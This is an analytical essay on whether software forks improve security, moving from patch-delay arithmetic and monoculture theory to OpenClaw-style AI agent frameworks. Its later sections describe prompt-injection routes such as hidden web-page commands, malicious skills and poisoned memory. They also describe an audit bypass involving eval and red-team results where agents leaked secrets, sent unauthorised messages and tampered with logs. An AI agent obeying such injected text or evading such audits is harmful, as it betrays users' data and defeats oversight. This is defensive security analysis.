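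A fork with fewer flaws can be somewhat slower to patch them than the original and still leave its users better off. A simple calculation shows how much slower it can be.

Suppose a fork's developers have removed a share *r* of the flaws that people later find in the original. After a fix becomes public, the original's users wait an average of *U* days for a release that contains it. The fork's users wait *F* days, counted from the same moment. For every 100 flaws, the original's users are exposed for 100 × *U* days in total, and the fork's users for 100 × (1 − *r*) × *F*. The fork leaves its users less exposed only if:

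(1 − *r*) × *F* < *U*

If the fork avoids half the flaws and the original takes 7 days, the fork must take less than 14. The limit changes quickly with the share removed:

| Share of flaws removed | The fork must release fixes within |
|---|---|
| 25% (about what LibreSSL achieved by removing code) | 9 days |
| 50% | 14 days |
| 80% | 35 days |
| 90% | 70 days |

Few of the forks in these studies would meet this requirement. A fork with a delay of 37 days, Neovim's median, would have to avoid 81 per cent of the original's flaws, and one with a delay of 200 days would have to avoid more than 96 per cent. The true requirement is probably stricter, because the formula uses the average delay, which a few very late fixes pull above the median.

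A fork's own mistakes lower the limit. If its developers introduce ten new flaws for every 100 in the original, and users wait 7 days for a fix to each new flaw, the limit in the 50 per cent example falls from 14 days to 12.6.

Many projects publish a fix and a release on the same day, which makes *U* zero. By this measure, the fork's users are then always worse off unless its maintainers had advance warning. But people take time to install a release. If everyone takes a week, the original's users are exposed for 7 days per flaw, and a fork with half the flaws can release its version up to a week later without increasing its users' total exposure above that of the original's users.

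The formula counts every flaw as equally harmful and leaves out defences that weaken an attack, so a hardened kernel could fail this test and still be the safer choice.

### Attacks within minutes of a fix

The calculation also counts every day after a fix becomes public as equally dangerous, although attackers need time to prepare. If they need 10 days, the original's users, who get the release after 7, are safe, while users of a fork that takes 13 are exposed for 3 days to each flaw it shares. If attackers are ready at once, both groups are exposed from the start, and it matters more that the fork has half as many flaws. Faster attacks therefore make slow fixes more dangerous for everyone, but they also strengthen the case for deleting code.

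AI seems to be making attacks much faster, though much of the evidence is anecdotal. Willison (2026) relays a report by Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language and until recently considered it reasonable to release a fix within a week or two. About ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion, a website began receiving requests that tested for that kind of flaw. The timing could be a coincidence, since automated scanners send such requests all the time, and none of the requests to the website is known to have succeeded. More persuasively, a quotation in Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, reports that Madhavapeddy's own AI agents found a way to exploit the flaw when told only roughly what it was about.

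*CyberBinGym* (2026) introduces a test of whether an AI agent can work out an attack from only the compiled program before and after a fix, which used to take an expert days or weeks. Attacking an open-source fork should be easier, since the attacker can read both the original's fix and the fork's code.

AI has also slowed the warnings that forks rely on. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, of which about three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers to the project's flaws in two or three days, but now takes three or four weeks. Fork maintainers who wait for the number would miss the 14-day limit before starting work.

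Private warnings are also becoming less useful. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes how Hyunwoo Kim found the Linux flaw "Dirty Frag" and reported it privately, then published the details and a working exploit after concluding that the flaw was no longer secret. Jericho argues that too many companies ship their own versions of Linux for all of them to release a fix together. On an Openwall mailing list, a maintainer who signs as Willy (2026) goes further and treats any flaw found by AI as already public, as do the Linux kernel's current rules. Willy removes unnecessary details from the commit message and releases the fix immediately.

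That is sensible for Willy's own users. Forks, however, lose the quiet months that protected Dogecoin and Litecoin in 2017.

The same technology can help them catch up. Pan and colleagues used a language model to port 310 changes from Vim to Neovim, and in 131 cases (42 per cent) its code matched what the developers had written. AI has improved a great deal since that 2024 study. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software vulnerabilities, by November 2026 agents had found, confirmed and fixed flaws in real programs without human help. Their fixes were most reliable when they used models available only to selected partners. A fork's maintainers could give an agent each upstream fix to adapt on the day it appears, but someone would still have to check the result and publish a release.

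## Does variety make an ecosystem safer? The theory

A fork can protect people who never install it. If some users move to a different program, a flaw in the original affects fewer machines, so attackers gain less by finding one. This benefit requires the programs to have different flaws, but a fork starts with the same flaws as the original.

### The case against one dominant program

The best-known argument for variety concerns Microsoft Windows, which had 94 per cent of the American consumer market in 2002. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called this dominance a monoculture, comparing it to a farm that grows a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaw. Spare computers protect a company against random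 breakdowns, but not against a worm that can infect the spares too.

In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer later worked out how this risk grows inside a company, assuming that an infection on one machine spreads to all the others. If each of *y* machines has a chance *x* of being infected from outside, the chance that they all end up infected is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. With 5,000 machines, that chance reaches 50 per cent when *x* is 1 in 7,200.

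Now suppose the company splits its machines equally among four systems, and no infection can cross from one system to another. Each group of 1,250 machines has a 16 per cent chance of infection. The chance that at least one group is infected is still 50 per cent, but the average share of machines infected drops from 50 to 16 per cent. The chance that all 5,000 machines are infected is about 1 in 1,600.

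Geer also gives the argument for monoculture. A company whose machines are all alike can manage its risks more consistently and has only one set of updates to install. Running four systems also helps a thief who wants a secret stored on every machine, since a flaw in any one system is enough. Variety therefore does more for society as a whole than for a single company.

Copies of a program can also differ without a fork. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft planned to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms, which Geer took as vindication. PaX's random memory addresses work in a similar way. An attack built for one copy may fail on another, while all the reviewers still work on the same program.

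### A model of exposure

Many attacks don't spread by themselves, so a simpler model is also useful. Suppose everyone runs one program, and attackers find 12 usable flaws in it each year, each of which exposes every user. If users instead divide equally among four programs with 12 flaws each, and no two programs share a flaw, attackers find 48 flaws a year. The average user is still exposed 12 times a year, but each flaw exposes only a quarter of users.

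The last column of the table assumes that harm grows with the square of the share of users reached, so an attack on all users does 16 times as much harm as an attack on a quarter of them. Harm could grow faster than the share of users reached if large attacks overwhelm the people who do repairs, but the square is only an illustration.

| | Events a year | Exposures per user | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
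| One program, 12 flaws | 12 reaching everyone | 12 | 12 |
| Four programs, 12 separate flaws each | 48 reaching a quarter | 12 | 3 |
| Four programs, 12 flaws each, 3 of them common to all | 3 reaching everyone, 36 reaching a quarter | 12 | 5.25 |
| Four programs, 18 separate flaws each | 72 reaching a quarter | 18 | 4.5 |

The third row shows that if the programs share even a few flaws, some events again reach every user. In the fourth row, the programs split the available reviewers, so each group misses more flaws and the average user is exposed 50% more often. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse one huge attack is than several smaller ones. But a fork doesn't always take reviewers from the original, because it may attract people who would never have worked on the original.

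The model also assumes that each version has an equal share of users, which overstates the benefit of forks. If the original keeps 85 per cent of users and three forks have 5 per cent each, a flaw in the original still affects 85 per cent.

### How many flaws operating systems share

In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) studied 2,270 vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems, recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database from 1994 to 2011, and counted how many affected both systems in each pair.

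| Pair | Relationship | Shared flaws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD and NetBSD | Fork and original | 45 of OpenBSD's 153 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | Separate systems | 2 of OpenBSD's 153 |
| Debian and Red Hat | Two Linux distributions | 66 of Debian's 213 |
| Windows 2003 and 2008 | Successive versions | 282 of Windows 2008's 334 |

OpenBSD shared 29 per cent of its flaws with the system it came from, but hardly any with Debian. Flaws that affected many systems were rare. Of the flaws that an attacker could use over a network against servers stripped of extra applications, 130 affected two systems, 43 affected three and seven affected more than three. The most widespread was in the code for TCP connections and affected six systems, three from the BSD family and three versions of Windows. It let an attacker put a machine out of service but not take it over.

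These counts are probably too low, because the database doesn't always list every system a flaw affects. One entry listed four systems but linked to notices from Debian and Red Hat, which were not among the four.

In 2014 McConachie cited an earlier version of this research to argue that three competing encryption libraries, OpenSSL, LibreSSL and GnuTLS, made the internet safer. The argument works well for GnuTLS, which has its own code, but less well for LibreSSL, which inherited most of the old flaws that people later found in OpenSSL.

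### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Writing a program from scratch avoids copied flaws, but the new program can still fail on the same inputs as existing ones. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to independently write the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

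Most of the programs were very reliable, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. They actually failed together on 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the mistakes appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds.

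Engineers had hoped to run several versions of a program side by side and let the majority decide, and some supporters of that method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misrepresenting their work. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that variety helped less than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. Their experiment covered a single problem, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines.

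A recent repetition with AI agents as programmers supports them. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents running 23 different models and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. These failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same error, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

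Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all three. Two rival programs written with the help of the same AI model may therefore share more mistakes than their separate code suggests.

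These experiments measured accidental failures on random inputs. An attacker chooses the input, so a mistake shared by every version can expose all of their users even if it rarely causes a failure by chance.

### The threat to leave

Forks can also help by putting pressure on the original's maintainers. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. Joyent gave way to the io.js developers because they were among the main contributors to Node.js and had shown that they could keep a fork going.

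A threat to leave is credible only if developers can maintain the fork and users can switch to it. An open-source licence gives people the right to copy the code but ensures neither. Grsecurity's users had that right but lacked the developers. Users may also be unable to switch. Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft kept its customers partly by tying its applications to Windows, and that people needed Microsoft Office because everyone they exchanged documents with used it. OpenSSL's interface had a similar effect on the Linux distributions that tried LibreSSL and then returned to OpenSSL.

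For a fork to push the original project to improve, the maintainers must also care about losing users. A company such as Redis loses customers to a fork, but unpaid volunteers may lose only some of their bug reports. OpenSSL reformed after Heartbleed more because of new funding than because of the forks.

Exit can even make matters worse for those who stay. Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained the loudest, are often the first to leave. When most of OpenOffice's developers left for LibreOffice, few remained who could reform OpenOffice from within.

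### Waiting for someone else to write the fix

Having several projects can also give each of them a reason to do less security work. Once somebody publishes a fix, every project with the same flaw can use it. Economists call such a fix a public good, and people tend to produce too few of them because they can benefit from other people's work for free.

Suppose several projects have the same flaw. A fix is worth *b* to each of them and costs *c* to write, and *c* is less than *b*. A project on its own would write the fix. If *n* projects decide without consulting each other, each would rather another did it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. When all the projects have the same probability of writing the fix and none can gain by changing it, the chance that all the others do nothing must equal *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody writes the fix is then (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).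 If the fix costs half of what it is worth to each project, that chance is 25 per cent with two projects and 40 per cent with four.

Real projects do better than this because their maintainers can talk to each other, as those of Redis and Valkey did. The original project's maintainers also usually receive the report and feel responsible for acting on it. And a cloud company that runs the software for customers may have enough at stake to write the fix regardless of what others do.

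In the model, anyone can also use a fix as it is, but a fork's maintainers often have to adapt it. A flaw that nobody fixes is a less likely failure than one where the original project's maintainers do nearly all the searching and repairing while the forks wait for the results. If those maintainers give up, every fork loses its main source of fixes.

### Different agents, same model

Agent frameworks can differ greatly in their code. Pirch and colleagues describe IronClaw, which has a core written in the programming language Rust, and Nanobot, which has a core of less than 6,000 lines of Python. But even frameworks that share no code can send their requests to the same language model. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tested three frameworks, OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with the same five models.

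If a sentence hidden in a web page can make a model email someone's private files to a stranger, the attack may work in every framework that uses the model, unless the framework blocks the email. This is the third row of the exposure table, with the model as the source of the shared flaws. An attack can also work across different models, as malicious plug-ins did in every unhardened set-up in that study.

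Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

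Adding models brings rapidly diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. That 5.2 per cent is just 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain, but the result suggests that comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together.

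Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. In tests of 15 open-weight models, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, the lower correlation reduces the share both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Using better models that each accept only 15 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

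The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. Shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

All four studies measured ordinary mistakes, and a malicious instruction that works on one model won't necessarily work on another that gets the same questions wrong. But if attacks follow the same pattern, switching to a model that resists them better will protect an agent's user more than switching to one that is merely different.

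## OpenClaw and the agent projects derived from it

OpenClaw is an open agent framework that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can manage a calendar, answer email, browse the web and run programs, so it needs access to nearly everything its user has. Several related projects offer the same kind of assistant with stronger protection. Most share none of OpenClaw's code, although people often call them all forks of it.

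### One task from message to result

Pirch and colleagues trace what happens when a user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet:

1. The message reaches the gateway, the part of the framework that connects to chat apps. The gateway checks whether the sender has permission to use the agent.
2. The framework assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its notes about the user (such as where they live), the earlier conversation and descriptions of the available tools and skills. It adds the user's message.
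3. The framework sends the prompt to the language model, which responds with a call to the weather tool.
4. The framework runs the tool, adds the forecast to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The model responds with a second call, to write the file.
5. The framework writes the spreadsheet and reports this to the model, which signals that the task is complete. The gateway sends a short reply through the chat app.

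The fourth step is the dangerous one. The forecast came from a stranger's website, but it is now in the same list as the user's request, and language models can't reliably separate information from instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, the website's owner hides a command in the page, and the model may follow it.

What an attacker could gain depends on what the agent can reach. OpenClaw holds keys for the model's service and logins for the user's accounts, has access to local files, and can run shell commands. It also starts work without a message, at scheduled times and during regular "heartbeat" checks. It can extend itself by installing skills from a marketplace or changing its own code. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model chooses the tool calls when the agent runs, so reading a skill in advance doesn't show exactly what the agent will do.

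Pirch and colleagues compare an agent framework to an operating system in which the language model is an untrusted user. An operating system's kernel limits what each user can access, whatever commands the user types. In many frameworks like OpenClaw, the code that handles the model's output has the same privileges as the code that opens files. OpenClaw doesn't run its tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment, unless the user sets one up.

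In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers say that limiting which files the agent could reach drew complaints from users, while loosening the limits risked security incidents. A separate project can be stricter because its users have chosen it for its strictness, as grsecurity's customers did.

### From weekend project to OpenClaw

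Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started OpenClaw in November 2025. *Agents Unleashed* lists its earlier names as WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University, attributes the change from Clawdbot to Moltbot to trademark pressure. "Clawdbot" sounded like Claude, Anthropic's language model.

When Steinberger renamed the project, scammers took over its old account names during the roughly ten seconds it took him to switch to the new ones, according to catalaize's *OpenClaw*. They used the accounts to promote a cryptocurrency token that briefly reached a market value of $16 million. Steinberger settled on the name OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

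By then the project was growing very fast. O'Reilly reports that it gained 25,000 GitHub stars in one day. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits. The AI Corner quotes Steinberger as saying that more than 18,000 people had submitted over 111,000 issues and proposed changes in eight months. Many of the proposals came from AI agents, and some contributors had hundreds open at once. The maintainers now use AI to review them.

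### Who controls OpenClaw

On 15 February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer OpenClaw to a new independent foundation (Willison, 2026). The transfer took months longer, although O'Reilly writes as if it had already happened by then. Volunteers were still managing the project when *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described its difficulties. *OpenClaw Foundation* (cussid-huaz, 2026), a set of notes on a 17 April talk, describes the foundation as "almost operational" but delayed by American banks.

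The foundation existed by the summer. OpenClaw describes it in *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* as an American non-profit with its first full-time staff, six in engineering and four in operations. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. Red Hat and Tencent assign employees to the project. Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*, 2026), and the project was still publishing releases in October (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*, 2026).

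The foundation promises to treat all AI companies equally and to keep the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. But Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones", while leading a team at OpenAI that works on improving the product. OpenAI also donates to the foundation and sells models that compete for OpenClaw's users.

The io.js developers forked Node.js to escape a similar dependence on one company, and they got a technical committee. OpenClaw's foundation has set up councils on subjects such as agent identity and testing, but its announcement mentions no committee that could overrule Steinberger. OpenAI has committed to supporting OpenClaw as an independent project. If OpenAI broke that commitment, the licence would let others continue from the existing code, but they would need enough engineers to keep up.

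### Which projects contain OpenClaw's code

Pirch and colleagues sort these agents by design into four categories. Vanilla variants, including OpenClaw, aim for many features and easy use. Security variants give up some features for stronger restrictions. Minimalistic variants keep the code small, and wrapper variants run an existing agent inside a protected environment.

These categories don't show where the code came from, which determines whose flaws a project inherits. *Lightweight Variants* (2026), a community guide to the smaller projects, describes Nanobot, ZeroClaw, NanoClaw and IronClaw as independent codebases. The programming languages support this for three of them, which are written in Rust or Python and so can't simply contain OpenClaw's TypeScript files. NEAR AI's *IronClaw* describes IronClaw as a "Rust reimplementation inspired by OpenClaw".

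Pirch and colleagues classified OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The table places NanoClaw and ZeroClaw according to the same definitions.

| Project | Category | Main language | Contains OpenClaw's code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Vanilla | TypeScript | It is the original |
| IronClaw | Security | Rust | No |
| NanoClaw | Security and minimalistic | TypeScript | No |
| ZeroClaw | Closest to vanilla | Rust | No |
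| Nanobot | Minimalistic | Python | No |
| NemoClaw | Wrapper | TypeScript | Yes, it installs an OpenClaw release |

ZeroClaw is a single program that connects to more than 30 chat services and can control hardware. It limits which folders and commands the agent may use, but it competes mainly on features. Nanobot began as a very small program from the University of Hong Kong. Its developers once advertised that it had 4,000 lines of code but no longer do, and they have added a web interface and multi-agent workflows. LibreSSL's codebase also grew again after its developers' first round of deletions.

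Companies also build products on OpenClaw. Microsoft's Scout, an assistant for businesses, uses OpenClaw's technology, and Microsoft contributes changes to OpenClaw itself. Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot's KimiClaw either make OpenClaw easier to set up or run it for the customer. The founder of ai.com advertised its product as a secure implementation of OpenClaw, but Willison thought it looked like vaporware because people could only reserve a name.

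IronClaw, PicoClaw and TinyClaw each share their name with another project. A second, unrelated IronClaw on GitHub claimed 13 layers of protection and more than 432 security tests, and *Lightweight Variants* warns that people had attributed those claims to NEAR AI's project. Someone choosing an agent for its security needs to check the repository's owner as well as its name.

### IronClaw's sandbox for tools

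IronClaw's main protection is to run untrusted tools in WebAssembly, a format for programs that can reach only what the surrounding software gives them. Suppose a tool needs to fetch the user's appointments from an online calendar:

1. The tool passes its web request to IronClaw, because it can't open a connection itself.
2. IronClaw checks the address against a list of approved sites and pages.
3. It scans the request for passwords or keys that the tool may be trying to send out.
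4. It adds the calendar password, which the tool never sees, and sends the request.
5. It scans the response for secrets before passing it to the tool.

A malicious weather tool therefore could not read the calendar password or send files to an unapproved address. But the sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw runs directly. It does not cover tools on separate servers, which the agent contacts through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Pirch and colleagues also found the permissions coarse, with only four available for sandboxed tools.

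NEAR AI lists Rust's memory safety as another advantage over OpenClaw. Rust prevents memory errors such as Heartbleed, but so does ordinary TypeScript code. Rewriting in Rust therefore removes fewer flaws than it would in a C program like OpenSSL.

IronClaw lacks some of OpenClaw's features and can't run OpenClaw's skills without changes. Users also have to install the PostgreSQL database and open a NEAR AI account, although IronClaw works with models from many other companies.

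### A container for each NanoClaw session

NanoCo's *NanoClaw* describes an agent that runs each active session in its own Docker container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. One small program outside the containers receives the user's messages and passes messages in and out through two queues. The agent may run any shell command, but the command runs inside the container and can reach only the folders the user has shared with it.

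NanoClaw also keeps account keys outside the container by default. A separate program called a vault adds the key to the agent's outgoing requests to a service. An attacker who controls the agent can't steal the key but may still be able to misuse it. For example, if the vault's rules let the agent send email, a prompt injection could make it send an email the user didn't want.

NanoClaw is far smaller than OpenClaw. By NanoCo's count, NanoClaw has about 29,300 lines of code and 12 direct dependencies (other people's packages that a program needs to run), while OpenClaw has 434,453 lines and 70 direct dependencies. A reviewer could read all of NanoClaw's code in days. These counts somewhat overstate NanoClaw's advantage because they leave out Docker, the vault and the outside software that runs the model's tool loop, all of which its users have to trust.

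NanoClaw's developers keep the core small by leaving out most chat services and tools. Each user makes a fork, and a coding agent adds what that user needs. Users have less code to worry about, but each has a fork to maintain. When NanoClaw's developers fix a flaw, the user or their coding agent has to merge the fix with changes that nobody else has seen. The coding agent may be able to do this easily, but the user still has to ask it to.

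### OpenClaw inside NemoClaw

NemoClaw leaves OpenClaw's features in place but restricts what the program can reach by installing a fresh copy in a sandbox called OpenShell. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes five layers of control, covering the network, files, running programs, gateway access and the use of AI models.

By default, OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection that isn't on an approved list. A rule can also name the program that may use a connection. For example, the standard rule for GitHub lets git, but no other program in the sandbox, reach the site. OpenShell identifies each program from the operating system's records and computes a digital fingerprint of its file. If an attacker replaces git with another program while the sandbox is running, the fingerprint no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection.

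When the agent tries an address that isn't on the list, the user can approve or refuse it. This protects users only if they read the requests. An approval lasts until the user rebuilds the sandbox from scratch, and a manipulated agent could send private data to any approved site. The optional "Personal" setting removes most of the network protection by letting any program in the sandbox contact almost any address on the two standard web ports.

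To get NemoClaw's protection, users also need at least 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk space, and they have to accept less stable software. NVIDIA (2026) labels it alpha software that is not ready for production, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) still describe version 0.0.140 as an early preview. NemoClaw can now run other agents, including Hermes, so its future no longer depends entirely on OpenClaw's.

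IronClaw's developers had to rebuild the agent to restrict its tools, whereas NemoClaw's developers could leave OpenClaw's code largely unchanged. NemoClaw is the more practical choice for people who already rely on OpenClaw's features, as long as they keep NemoClaw's network rules strict.

### How shared code affects flaws and fixes

A gap in OpenClaw's security audit also affects NemoClaw because it contains the same audit. The audit searches for uses of eval, a function that runs text as code, but misses them if the opening bracket is on the next line. Pirch and colleagues could exploit this gap in both projects. The attack did not apply to IronClaw or Nanobot.

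When OpenClaw's maintainers correct such a mistake, NemoClaw's maintainers can adopt the whole corrected release. They choose one OpenClaw version at a time, such as 2026.5.22, and NVIDIA tells people with existing sandboxes to run a rebuild command to get it. These users therefore get the fix only after NemoClaw adopts the release and they run the command. Companies that build products on OpenClaw can also adopt whole releases, but their fixes are delayed in the same way, and their customers may not know which OpenClaw version a product uses.

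IronClaw's maintainers can't copy OpenClaw's fixes. They have to read each notice about OpenClaw and work out whether their own code has a similar problem. They also have to find their own errors, with far fewer people looking.

Reimplementations avoid OpenClaw's coding errors but can still copy weaknesses in its design. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, including IronClaw and Nanobot, put trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt. IronClaw's developers track which of OpenClaw's features they have matched. This helps users who want to switch, but matching a feature may also reproduce its design flaw.

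Users can also bring problems with them when they switch from OpenClaw. ZeroClaw Labs provides a command that imports a user's OpenClaw memory, files and settings. If a prompt injection has planted a false note in the old agent's memory, the import could copy it into the new agent's memory. Starting with an empty memory is probably safer for anyone who switches because they suspect an attack.

The best-known reimplementations were still active in October 2026. *Lightweight Variants* records new code in the IronClaw, NanoClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot repositories around the 18th. But VibeClaw, which runs in a web browser, had been inactive since April, and an Android version of ZeroClaw had closed after its last update in March. If one of these projects stops, its users can't get fixes from OpenClaw and have to move to another program.

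### Why 81,000 forks are not 81,000 products

GitHub counted about 81,000 forks of OpenClaw in August 2026. Nearly all of them must be social forks or unused copies. GitHub counts every copy made to propose a change, even if its owner never touches it again. 18,000 people had opened an issue or proposed a change, so even if each of them had made a fork, more than three-quarters of the forks would belong to other people.

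In the study by Zhou and colleagues, about one in 3,100 of the initial GitHub forks was a hard fork, meaning a separate product. At that rate, a rough estimate for OpenClaw is 26 hard forks. The true number could easily be several times higher, because OpenClaw is unusually popular and the study's method missed some hard forks, but thousands of rival products are very unlikely.

The count of 81,000 also leaves out the most important rivals, IronClaw, ZeroClaw, NanoClaw and Nanobot, because they began as new repositories. It also excludes the private copies that companies keep on their own servers. Steinberger told GitHub that companies by default maintain a fork of the open-source software they use and don't contribute back. Outsiders can't check whether these copies have the latest fixes.

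### AutoGen and the Cline family

Other agent frameworks have had hard forks. In 2023 Microsoft published AutoGen, a framework in which AI agents work together by exchanging messages. In November 2024 some of its creators forked the existing version as AG2 and continued it outside Microsoft, while Microsoft rewrote AutoGen.

At first, the AG2 group controlled the package name through which many Python programmers installed AutoGen. Those who updated the package got the fork, perhaps without noticing. After the OpenOffice split, by contrast, the old name stayed with the project that most developers had left. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, and limited AutoGen to maintenance, so users who had stayed with the original also had to plan a move.

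Cline is a coding agent that works inside the VS Code editor. Roo Code forked from it in 2024, and Kilo Code forked from Roo Code in 2025. When Cline's maintainers fix code that all three projects share, Kilo Code's maintainers must either wait for Roo Code's maintainers to adopt the fix or watch both upstream projects themselves. Android phones get their kernel fixes through a similar chain.

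## Attack tests on OpenClaw and its variants

Since March 2026, several research groups have attacked OpenClaw and related agents in controlled tests. Their results help show which agents withstand which attacks, but not how often real users face attacks.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot, the most popular agent in each of their four categories. They installed each one in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and restored a clean copy before every test so that no attack could affect the next. A monitor in the operating system recorded each agent's actions as they happened, because a later action might undo the damage before anyone checked.

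Five of the 16 attacks used a malicious skill. The other 11 came from a person who could send the agent messages. All four agents used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, and mostly kept their default settings. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Aim of the attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent run unapproved commands or code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
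| Cross from one user or skill to another | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Read or change protected files and settings | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Send unauthorised messages or web requests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tamper with logs or evade the security audit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Successful attacks** | **16** | **16** | **11** | **7** | **7** |
| Attacks that did not apply | | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user got the agent to reveal a secret that another user had told it. In the other, the attacker made the agent send a message to a third person. The first attack poses little risk to someone who is the only user of their agent, but it is a serious risk for a family or company that shares one.

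NemoClaw's results fit its design as a wrapper. It blocked four of the five attacks on protected files and settings, as well as the request to an arbitrary website. But the users' conversations, the skills and the agent's memory are all inside the same sandbox, so NemoClaw did nothing to keep them apart.

A careful owner could get better results than these, for example by turning on OpenClaw's optional sandbox. Pirch and colleagues reply that stricter settings require expert knowledge and that an agent should be secure by default. That is a fair standard for a product, but testing default settings doesn't show which agent an expert could make safest.

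### Why Nanobot matched IronClaw

IronClaw's developers prioritized security and Nanobot's prioritized keeping the program small, but seven attacks worked on each. Their weaknesses differed, since all seven successful attacks on IronClaw came from people sending messages, while four of the seven on Nanobot used malicious skills.

Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features, according to Pirch and colleagues. All four required a skill. Of the attacks that did apply, 7 of 12 succeeded on IronClaw and 7 of 15 on Nanobot. IronClaw looks worse by this count, but the count is harsh because it ignores the attacks that IronClaw's users are protected from, even if they give up some features for that protection.

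The researchers also turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which works only on Linux and is off by default, because the project's documentation recommends it. They left OpenClaw's sandbox off. Nanobot resisted all five attacks on protected files and settings, probably more because of the sandbox than because of its small codebase.

A newer test supports this. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) kept every agent's default settings and found Nanobot about as easy to attack as OpenClaw. The attacks relied on malicious text rather than coding errors, and a short program can pass such text to the model just as a long one does. Deleting code protected LibreSSL's users because the flaws were in the code, but it offers much less protection against an attack on the model.

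### Company products built on OpenClaw

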